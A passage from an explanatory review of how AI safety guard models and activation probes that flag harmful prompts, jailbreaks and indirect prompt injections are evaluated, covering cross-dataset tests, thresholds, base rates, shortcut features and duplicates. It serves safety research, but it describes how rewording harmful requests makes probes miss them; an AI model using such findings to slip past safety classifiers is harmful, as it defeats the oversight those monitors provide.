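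The tables also rarely control for differences in policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran each model as its developer recommends. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard therefore used their built-in policies, while ShieldGemma and gpt-oss-safeguard received policies that Artificial Analysis wrote. No model received the policy behind a dataset's labels. This reasonably simulates an operator who uses a model as supplied, but it counts disagreements about what is harmful as errors. Llama Guard's gain of 0.035 from a better instruction is larger than many of the differences between leading models.

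Papers differ in how they score Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label. *Safety Reconstructed* and Harsh and colleagues count it as unsafe, while *Shieldstral* averages the results of counting it as unsafe and as safe. In the comparison of 14 models, counting it as safe would lower Qwen3Guard's recall from 84% to 47% and its rank from first to tenth.

Most of these tables also give no confidence intervals, although many of the differences are small. For example, LLaDA-Guard's average F1 is 84.91% and WildGuard's is 84.83%. XSTest, one of the six test sets in that average, has 450 prompts, so a model that gets about 90% of them right has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, and the uncertainty in F1 is similar. XSTest alone therefore adds about 0.2 points of uncertainty to a model's average, more than twice the difference between these two models. Results can differ even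 more between test runs. The published AUPRC of the original Llama Guard on ToxicChat is 0.626, 0.664 or 0.798, depending on who ran the test and which prompts they used.

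## Experiments that train on some datasets and test on others

The models in published comparisons differ in size, training data, policy and threshold. An experimenter can remove most of these differences by training copies of one model on different datasets and testing every copy on the same prompts, as Lin and colleagues did with RoBERTa on ToxicChat. Any difference in scores must then come from the training data or from chance variation between training runs.

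Hate-speech researchers used this design before guard models existed, often training on posts from one platform and testing on comments from another. In *All You Need Is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) retrained seven published models and found that the models did well only on the kind of data they had been trained on. They concluded that the type of data and the labelling criteria matter more than the model's architecture.

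### Reading a train-by-test matrix by row and by column

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained separate copies of a guard model called LEG on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, then tested each copy on all three. LEG adds two outputs to DeBERTa, a small language model. One labels the prompt, and the other marks the words that make it unsafe. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) did the same with LR-Guard, which builds on an 8B Llama model. LR-Guard learns from written arguments for a safe and an unsafe reading of each prompt, but at test time 32 extra tokens replace the arguments.

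These are the F1 scores in per cent, with the largest LEG (304M parameters) first and LR-Guard second:

| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.5 / 88.0 | 79.0 / 82.9 | 70.0 / 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.6 / 82.3 | 87.7 / 88.9 | 61.7 / 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 78.0 / 79.4 | 67.5 / 73.8 | 78.6 / 83.7 |

On every test dataset, the copy trained on the matching dataset does best. LEG's AUPRC averages 84.6% on matching data and 73.0% on the rest, while LR-Guard's averages 86.9% and 76.3%. LR-Guard, a much larger model, scores two to three points higher than LEG, but its gap between matching and other data is only about one point smaller.

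If S(a, b) is the score of a copy of the classifier trained on dataset a and tested on dataset b, the usual generalisation gap is S(a, a) − S(a, b), which compares two scores in the same row. The alternative, S(b, b) − S(a, b), compares two scores in the same column and so keeps the test set fixed. The row gap exceeds the column gap by S(a, a) − S(b, b), the difference between the in-distribution scores on the two datasets.

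This difference can be large. When LEG is trained on Aegis 2.0, its F1 is 17.6 points lower on ToxicChat than on its own test set. The copy trained on ToxicChat scores 78.6% there, so the column gap is 8.6 points. In the other direction, the column gap is 9.5 points, even though the ToxicChat copy loses only half a point when tested on Aegis 2.0, which on its own would suggest nearly perfect generalisation.

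Column gaps still partly reflect differences in how the datasets define harm and how much training data they provide, since WildGuardMix is many times larger than ToxicChat.

### How much of the F1 gap comes from the threshold and base rate

Islam and colleagues also published the recall and false-positive rate for one of their three training runs. From these we can compute balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and one minus the FPR, which doesn't depend on the base rate. For LR-Guard, in per cent:

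| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.9 | 85.0 | 90.9 |
| WildGuardMix | 77.0 | 90.3 | 92.6 |
| ToxicChat | 79.9 | 78.0 | 92.0 |

On ToxicChat, the WildGuardMix copy is 14 points behind the ToxicChat copy by F1 in this run, but slightly ahead by balanced accuracy. It catches 90.6% of the toxic prompts and flags 5.3% of the harmless ones, while the ToxicChat copy catches 85.4% and flags 1.4%. Because only about 7% of the prompts are toxic, the extra false positives lower the WildGuardMix copy's precision to 57%, compared with 83% for the ToxicChat copy. If half the prompts were toxic, the same recall and FPR would give the WildGuardMix copy an F1 of 92% and the ToxicChat copy 91%.

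So the F1 gap on ToxicChat comes largely from a threshold that is too low for a dataset with few harmful prompts. The gap still matters to an operator, because the WildGuardMix copy raises almost four times as many false alarms. We can't tell which copy ranks prompts better, since we have results at only one threshold for each.

The gaps remain on the other two datasets. The WildGuardMix copy flags 40% of the safe prompts in Aegis 2.0. This is partly obscured in F1, because 54% of those test prompts are unsafe and false positives reduce precision less. The copy is 6 points behind by F1 and 10 by balanced accuracy. The ToxicChat copy catches only 63% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, while the copy trained on WildGuardMix catches 87%. ToxicChat's narrower definition of harm probably explains part of this difference.

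A badly chosen threshold can also hide a gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. The 86M version of LEG trained on ToxicChat got an F1 of only 68.7% on that dataset, one point more than the copy trained on Aegis 2.0. Islam and Surdeanu found that it flagged too much, with about 90% recall and 54% precision. Choosing the threshold on ToxicChat's development data raised its F1 to 75%.

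### The same comparison in AUPRC

Most of these experiments report F1, accuracy or AUROC, but *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) reports AUPRC. It tests guard models both on the dataset they were trained on and, without further training, on other datasets. Its method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional weights beside them. These turn a chat model into a guard model, and the system switches them off when it writes replies. This adds 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than a separate guard model would.

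Llama Guard's low score on ToxicChat is probably due in part to its not having been trained on that dataset. *LoRA-Guard* reports an AUPRC of 0.63 for the released model and 0.81 after fine-tuning all its weights on ToxicChat. ToxicChat-T5, a smaller model trained on the same dataset, reaches 0.89.

Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.32 lower on ToxicChat than on its own test set. Training on ToxicChat recovers 0.18 of this without changing the base rate, so more than half of the drop was avoidable and came from unfamiliar prompts or a different definition of toxicity. ToxicChat's lower base rate could account for the rest, but it doesn't prevent a high score, since ToxicChat-T5 reached 0.89. Some of the improvement from training on ToxicChat may come from learning quirks that its training and test halves share, which would not help on prompts from another chatbot.

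### Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out experiment

Each model in a matrix is trained on one dataset, but most developers train on several, so leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing is closer to their situation. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and "indirect injections", instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. This range is broader than the definitions of harm in most guard-model datasets.

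His classifiers are probes. For each prompt, he recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the user's message, a vector h of 4,096 numbers from the model's final layer. Logistic regression then learned a weight for each number and computed

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

He compared two ways of testing these probes. In five-fold cross-validation, he split the prompts at random into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so each test part contained prompts from the same datasets as the training data. For LODO, he merged two very similar datasets and trained 17 probes, each on all the datasets but one. AUROC was 0.996 with cross-validation and 0.912 with LODO.

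The gap also appeared in three other models:

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The scores in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. The four cross-validation scores are almost identical, so they would not have helped anyone choose between these models. The LODO scores may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer's activations to use partly by LODO accuracy.

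Six datasets came with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy on each:

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy when left out of training | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
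| Deepset (injections) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (injections) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset. Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, which gives a standard error of almost four points, so the gap between its two accuracies could easily be zero.

One model's failures were also hard to predict from another's. On InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, the left-out accuracy was 98.9% with Llama's activations and 0% with the smaller Qwen's.

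Performance also depends on how unfamiliar the left-out data are. Fomin repeated the test, leaving out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71% to 45% when both datasets of such requests were left out, but accuracy on jailbreaks and indirect injections fell by only about one point.

### What the pooled AUROC measures

Unlike AUPRC, AUROC doesn't depend on the share of prompts that are malicious. This hardly matters for the 8.4-point gap, because cross-validation and LODO score the same prompts with the same labels. It matters more when comparing individual datasets. BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections, is 95% malicious, so random scoring would give it an average precision of about 0.95. BIPIA has the lowest LODO AUROC (0.655) of the six datasets that contain both classes, but Qualifire, which is 40% malicious, has the lowest average precision (0.719).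 A gap in average AUPRC would therefore understate how badly the probe ranks BIPIA's prompts.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so AUROC can't be computed on them separately, and Fomin pooled all the predictions. Based on the dataset sizes, about 98% of the pairs of malicious and harmless prompts compared in the pooled AUROC come from two different datasets. A classifier that only recognised which dataset a prompt came from, and scored it by that dataset's share of malicious prompts, would get a pooled AUROC of about 0.97, so the cross-validation score of 0.996 is much less impressive than it looks.

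Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features derived from the activations and 89.1% of the time using the activations themselves. This doesn't prove that the safety probe relied on the source dataset, but the information was available to it.

Pooling can also lower the LODO score, because each dataset's scores come from a different probe and may be higher or lower overall. The best threshold by F1 varied from 0.01 on BIPIA and Deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav, so the scores seem to shift. A small neural network had a pooled LODO AUROC of only 0.841, yet its accuracy was less than two points below that of logistic regression. Some of the 8.4-point gap may therefore come from shifted scores rather than worse ranking within datasets.

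Thresholds explain only part of the accuracy gaps. Using 0.5 instead of the best threshold lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 on Deepset, but by less than one on Jayavibhav, which has the largest gap in the table. The probe must therefore rank Jayavibhav's prompts badly or give predictions that conflict with the labels.

Single-class datasets make it easier to exploit the source, but the gap also appears without them. On five of the mixed datasets, Fomin found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points. He also reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included, but this can't be right for the main probe. That probe's LODO accuracy averages 74% on those six datasets, so the gap could be at most 26 points.

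### Shortcuts and seven attempted remedies

To find out what the probes relied on, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. People can often interpret these features, for example as "toxic roleplay" or "garbled characters". He trained a probe on the features and measured how much of each feature's weight survived when one dataset was missing:

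r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j,

where w_j is the weight of feature j in the full probe and w_j^(−i) its weight without dataset i. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when he left out Jayavibhav, so its retention was at most 0.03.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7. Eight of Llama's 14 shortcuts hardly distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones. The other six were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so checking that ratio would not have revealed them.

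A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. For example, a feature for instructions hidden in tool output could describe a real attack, but it would lose most of its weight if the only dataset with such attacks were left out of training, because the probe would have lost the relevant examples.

When Fomin removed the 14 features, the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much of the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. He also tried seven remedies, with these changes in LODO accuracy:

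| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training the classifier to hide a prompt's source from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Giving smaller datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Giving every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
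| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |

The last remedy removes the directions (weighted combinations of activations) that identify a prompt's source. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the source must also carry some information about safety.

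These results are in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point gap in AUROC. A remedy could improve the ranking without improving accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Fomin tried only a limited range of settings for each remedy.

### An untrained model as a reference

Cross-validation and LODO compare a classifier with itself. Another approach compares it with a model that was not trained on any of the datasets for this task. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained two 400M-parameter language models on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which reads it from left to right. They updated all the weights in some versions and used LoRA in others. Some versions produced a score through an added output layer (a "head"), while others wrote a verdict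 in words. They repeated most versions 15 times with different random seeds.

The reference was Ministral 3 8B Instruct, a general chat model that simply received an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The tests outside Aegis 2.0 included ToxicChat and WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic jailbreaks and harmless prompts in a similar style. A third, OR-Bench, has harmless prompts that look harmful and a smaller set of toxic ones. The first three columns are balanced accuracy, in per cent:

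| | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, all weights | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1 | 92.7 |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7 | 78.4 |
| Decoder, written verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 81.8 |
| Prompted 8B model | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6 | 94.7 |

All eight trained versions beat the 8B model's written verdicts on Aegis 2.0. On WildJailbreak they trailed it by 8 to 23 points, and on OR-Bench they flagged 27% to 66% of the harmless prompts, compared with 2% to 3% for the 8B model. The 8B model also caught more of the toxic prompts than any trained version, so its low rate on harmless prompts was not a result of flagging very little. Results on ToxicChat were mixed.

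So many false alarms could mean that the threshold was too low. The training data gave some reason to expect this, because 5,000 repeated unsafe prompts had raised the share of unsafe examples to 59%. Alderete and colleagues therefore computed AUROC for the versions with a head. For the 8B model, they used the relative probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" as scores. Adding their published differences to the 8B model's AUROC gives these values:

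| | Aegis 2.0 | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, all weights | 0.927 | 0.773 | 0.925 | 0.918 |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 0.871 | 0.560 | 0.835 | 0.653 |
| Prompted 8B model | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.951 | 0.994 |

On all three outside datasets, every version with a head ranked prompts worse than the 8B model did, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. The researchers also adjusted each classifier's threshold until its recall matched the 8B model's. The trained classifiers then flagged 20% to 50% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 5% for the 8B model, and 30% to 87% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, compared with 3%.

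The encoder's AUROC is practically the same on ToxicChat as on Aegis 2.0, so by the usual measure it has no generalisation gap. But the 8B model does much better on ToxicChat, which suggests that ToxicChat's prompts are easier to rank. The encoder leads the 8B model by 0.065 on Aegis 2.0 and trails it by 0.026 on ToxicChat. A model can therefore keep the same score on an easier outside test and still do worse relative to another model.

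The experiment doesn't show that prompting generalises better than training for models of the same size, because the 8B model is 20 times larger and its original training data may have included the outside datasets. The 8B model also never learned Aegis 2.0's definition of harm, which probably lowered its score on that dataset and made the trained models' lead look larger.

LR-Guard, which was trained on WildGuardMix, did well on WildJailbreak, catching 96.7% of its jailbreaks with an FPR of 9%, though on a different sample. LR-Guard is much larger than the 400M models, but its training data were also closer to the test data, since many of the same researchers made WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Islam and colleagues call this result out-of-domain, which is true only in the sense that they did not train on WildJailbreak itself.

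### Small differences at home and large ones elsewhere

Classifiers with similar scores on Aegis 2.0 could behave very differently on other data. For each trained version, the standard deviation between seeds was at most two points for balanced accuracy on Aegis 2.0, but 9 to 20 points for the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged. A developer who trains one classifier and tests it only on familiar data could easily get one that flags twice as many harmless prompts as another run would.

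The training target also had larger effects outside Aegis 2.0. Alderete and colleagues trained some decoders to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict, so the reason can't influence the verdict at test time. With LoRA, training on reasons raised balanced accuracy by 4 points on Aegis 2.0 and by 13 on WildJailbreak, and reduced the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged from 66% to 29%. Training on a fixed sentence of the same length gave no improvement on Aegis 2.0, so the content of the reasons mattered. Part of the 4-point gain may come from a poorly chosen learning rate for the version without reasons, which scored 1.7 points higher when the researchers halved that rate.

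In another test, they wrote the Aegis 2.0 test prompts entirely in capital letters. This is close to pure covariate shift, since the meaning, labels and base rate stay the same. Balanced accuracy fell by 8 to 23 points. The best encoder fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, and the decoder with a head and all weights updated fell from 80.8% to 57.6%. These losses can't be due to a new definition of harm or harder requests.

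### Duplicates between training and test data

Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in Aegis 2.0 (11%) repeated a prompt from the training data. They removed these rows, along with 36 whose text was missing, before scoring their models. Researchers who use the released test set unchanged may get an ID score that partly reflects memorised prompts, which would overstate the generalisation gap.

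The duplicates probably have little effect on accuracy here, because 34 of the 219 have a different label in the training data. A classifier that had memorised every training label would get 185 of the duplicates right, or 84%. If it were right on 78% of the remaining test prompts, the duplicates would raise its overall accuracy by less than one point. If all the labels matched, the gain would be about 2.5 points.

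Duplicates also occur between datasets, where they have the opposite effect on the gap. Islam and Surdeanu compared each test prompt with the most similar prompt in each of the other training sets. For 10.2% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, WildGuardMix contained a training prompt with at least 90% of the words in common, ignoring very common words. This is nearly as much overlap as Aegis 2.0 has with its own training data, probably because both datasets took prompts from Anthropic. The F1 of about 82% for models trained on WildGuardMix and tested on Aegis 2.0 is therefore only partly an OOD result. For the other five pairs of datasets, the share was 2.4% or less.

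Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing doesn't by itself keep test prompts out of the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of his prompts, all harmless, had an exact copy in another dataset. When he left out one dataset, copies of its prompts in the others stayed in the training data. Removing them would probably lower the LODO score and widen the gap between it and the in-distribution score.

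## Experiments on why classifiers fail on new data

Fomin's probes had access to information about which dataset a prompt came from, but that doesn't explain why safety classifiers fail on new data. A classifier may learn surface patterns, such as trigger words or a typical way of phrasing requests, that go together with harm only in its training data. Alternatively, it may learn its training policy well but fail because the new dataset follows a different policy, in which case its "mistakes" reflect disagreements between the people who labelled the two datasets.

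Three experiments can help separate these explanations:

| Experiment | If the classifier relies on surface patterns | If the policies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reword prompts but keep their meaning | Scores change | Scores stay about the same |
| Change the meaning but keep most of the wording | Scores stay about the same | Scores change |
| Relabel the new data under the training policy | Most errors remain | Most errors disappear |

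A classifier can have both problems, in which case the results would fall somewhere in between.

### Probes that miss nearly all harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether probes rely on surface patterns. They trained each probe on a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt, taking the harmful prompts from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on in-distribution data.

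Wang and colleagues trained 14 probes on seven models for their out-of-distribution tests. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on Dolly, which contains only harmless requests, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful ones. They describe the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but some drops on Dolly were as small as 4 points. Every drop on HarmBench and AdvBench was at least 56 points.

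Because each test set has only one class, accuracy on Dolly is one minus the FPR, and accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is recall. An accuracy of zero on HarmBench means every prompt scored below the threshold. That could happen even with a perfect ranking, if the threshold were too high. AUPRC can't show whether the ranking or the threshold caused the failure on datasets with only one class.

Comparing the share of prompts flagged in each dataset gives some information about ranking. These are the results for four of the probes:

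| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

At least part of the failure is a loss of ranking. If the only problem were that the threshold was too high, the probes would have flagged almost nothing in Dolly either, but nine of the 14 flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. The probe in the last row scored about 51 of the 500 Dolly prompts above all 200 HarmBench prompts. On the two datasets combined, its AUPRC can be at most 0.60 and its AUROC at most 0.90, even if it ranked everything below the threshold perfectly.

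The probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that classified questions as harmful would do well in distribution, miss most of the prompts in HarmBench and flag some of the harmless questions in Dolly.

A difference in policy is not a plausible explanation here, because the labels are not controversial. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models correctly classified every Dolly prompt and at least 96.5% of the HarmBench and AdvBench prompts.

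### Changing the meaning or the wording

Wang and colleagues then compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often single words or pairs of words occur in harmful and harmless training prompts. Its in-distribution accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore almost enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes used it. The comparison covers only in-distribution data, so it doesn't show whether naive Bayes fails on the same new prompts as the probes.

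A classifier can separate harmful from harmless prompts in some datasets by punctuation alone. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that all the harmful prompts from AdvBench ended in a full stop and almost none of the harmless prompts from Alpaca did. A classifier that used only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99.

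Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones, changing the meaning but keeping most of the wording. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original datasets flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing what they asked for, and the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, it fell from 79% to 2%.

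This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. But their training data had no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so phrasing was a reliable sign of harm during training. The results therefore reflect the training data as much as the probes. Testing whether the probes still detect harmful prompts after rephrasing would also help.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that a minor paraphrase of a chatbot's response can also change a guard model's verdict from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

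A probe could flag both "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" and still score the bomb prompt higher, so the share of prompts flagged doesn't measure how well the probe ranks them. An AUROC computed on the original and harmless versions together would measure this.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports such a comparison for probes that detect indirect injections, which Fomin's data also included. In applications from the training data, a standard probe flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", which are matched examples without the attack. In new applications, it ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins with an AUROC of 0.78. A probe trained with clean twins ranked them better, with an AUROC of 0.85, but its scores were lower overall, so it caught only 58% of these attacks at its default threshold, compared with 95% for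 the standard probe.

### Probes trained on prompts with the same alarming words

If probes learn trigger words because those words predict the label, training data with the same words in both classes should produce better probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for four models on XSTest, where the safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. He tested each probe on types of prompt left out of its training data. For comparison, he trained a classifier on the text alone, using sequences of three to five characters.

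He then trained both kinds of classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, using 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. These are the AUROC values:

| Classifier | XSTest, types left out of training | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
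| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes clearly use more information than the text classifier. On OR-Bench, their lead shrinks to 0.03 for Llama and 0.20 for the largest Qwen model. The base rate can't cause these drops in AUROC. The difficulty of OR-Bench is also unlikely to explain them, because the prompted 8B model in Alderete and colleagues' experiment had an AUROC of 0.994 there, so a model that understands the requests can rank them well. Most of the drop is therefore probably a real loss of ranking ability.

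The probes' scores also shifted between XSTest and OR-Bench. At the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Choosing a new threshold would raise recall but cause many more false alarms. At their default threshold, for instance, the probes caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts but also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so testing only on ordinary harmless prompts would not have revealed the high false-alarm rate.

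### Harmfulness as a direction in the activations

Some evidence suggests that language models do represent harmfulness in a general way. Llorente-Saguer looked for a direction in the activations along which harmful and harmless prompts separate. The simplest version takes the difference between the average activations of the two classes,

w = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖,

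and scores a prompt with activations h by h · w. A second version adjusts w to put as many pairs of harmful and harmless prompts as possible in the right order.

He fitted both versions on only 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, after removing final punctuation. The adjusted version had a mean AUROC of 0.982 across 12 small models. It worked about as well on models whose tendency to refuse had been removed, so it is not just detecting that the model is about to refuse.

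The figure of 0.982 mixes in-distribution and OOD data. AdvBench supplied 370 of the 670 harmful test prompts, and Alpaca supplied 500 of the 750 harmless ones, though none of these were used for fitting. Llorente-Saguer also gives AUROC for each pair of sources:

| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
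| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

Only the first value is fully in distribution. When both sources are new, AUROC is 0.975 to 0.979, a gap of less than 0.02.

This is much better than the results in *False Sense of Security*, perhaps because the datasets were more alike. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mostly of direct instructions, so moving between them is a smaller change than moving from harmful questions to harmful instructions. The harmful prompts are also easier to separate from XSTest's safe prompts than from Alpaca, even though the XSTest prompts were written to look dangerous. Since XSTest consists mostly of questions, the direction may partly reflect the form of the prompt. Including XSTest's unsafe questions would have made the test harder.

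A classifier with a high AUROC can also miss many harmful prompts. The simple and adjusted directions had AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982, but at a false positive rate of 1% they caught 71% and 80% of harmful prompts. Two ways of reading activations from the same layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and both separated the classes well, so there is no single "harmfulness direction".

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten from Alpaca. Mean accuracy was 90% on held-out data from the same sources. The out-of-distribution test used 100 prompts from HarmBench and 100 school maths problems, and the researchers scored each prompt by the highest of its 55 probe scores. Mean accuracy fell to 65%, compared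 with 50% for guessing, even though maths problems are easy to tell from harmful requests. Accuracy was higher than this average at some middle layers.

The 55 directions were nearly parallel. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This could mean that the model represents all kinds of harm in much the same way, but the shared harmless data could produce the same result. If each probe's direction is roughly the difference between two averages, then

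μ_k − μ_Alpaca = (μ_all − μ_Alpaca) + (μ_k − μ_all),

where μ_k is the average for one kind of harm and μ_all the average over all 55. The first term is the same for every probe and includes any difference in style between the harmful dataset and Alpaca. If it is large, the directions will be nearly parallel whatever the model knows about harm. Harmless prompts in the same style as the harmful ones would help rule this out.

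The shared direction affects the model's behaviour. When Shah and colleagues shifted the activations along it, the success rate of an automated jailbreak fell from 94% to 50%. The direction therefore does more than identify the dataset, but this result doesn't show that a classifier based on it would work on new data.

### Probes trained on WildGuardMix

Probes can transfer much better when their training data are more varied. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on about 69,000 examples from WildGuardMix and tested them on three other datasets. Its main method adds products of up to five activations to a linear probe, so that the probe can respond to combinations of activations.

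On HarmBench, Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe for Gemma 3 27B had a recall of 99%, while the two probes that Wang and colleagues trained on the same model had recalls of 0% and 16.5%. Oldfield and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens and used a different layer, but their training data probably mattered more. They used WildGuardMix, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and is far larger than the sets of at most 1,000 prompts that Wang and colleagues used for each probe.

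These are the results for the probe with the added terms, in per cent. The last column is the F1 that the same recall and FPR would give if 45% of prompts were harmful, as in the WildGuardMix test set:

| Test set | Share harmful | Recall | FPR | Precision | F1 | F1 at 45% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 45 | | | | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| ToxicChat | 7 | 82.2 | 8.0 | 44.4 | 57.7 | 86 |
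| OpenAI Moderation | 31 | 90.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 | 69.0 | 79 |

The base rate of harmful prompts explains most of the low precision on ToxicChat, although Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to different definitions of harm. F1 falls by 31 points from WildGuardMix to ToxicChat, but would fall by only about 3 if both datasets had the same share of harmful prompts. On OpenAI Moderation, about half of the 20-point drop would remain. The probe flags almost a third of the harmless items there, which could be due to a different definition of harm but not to a different base rate.

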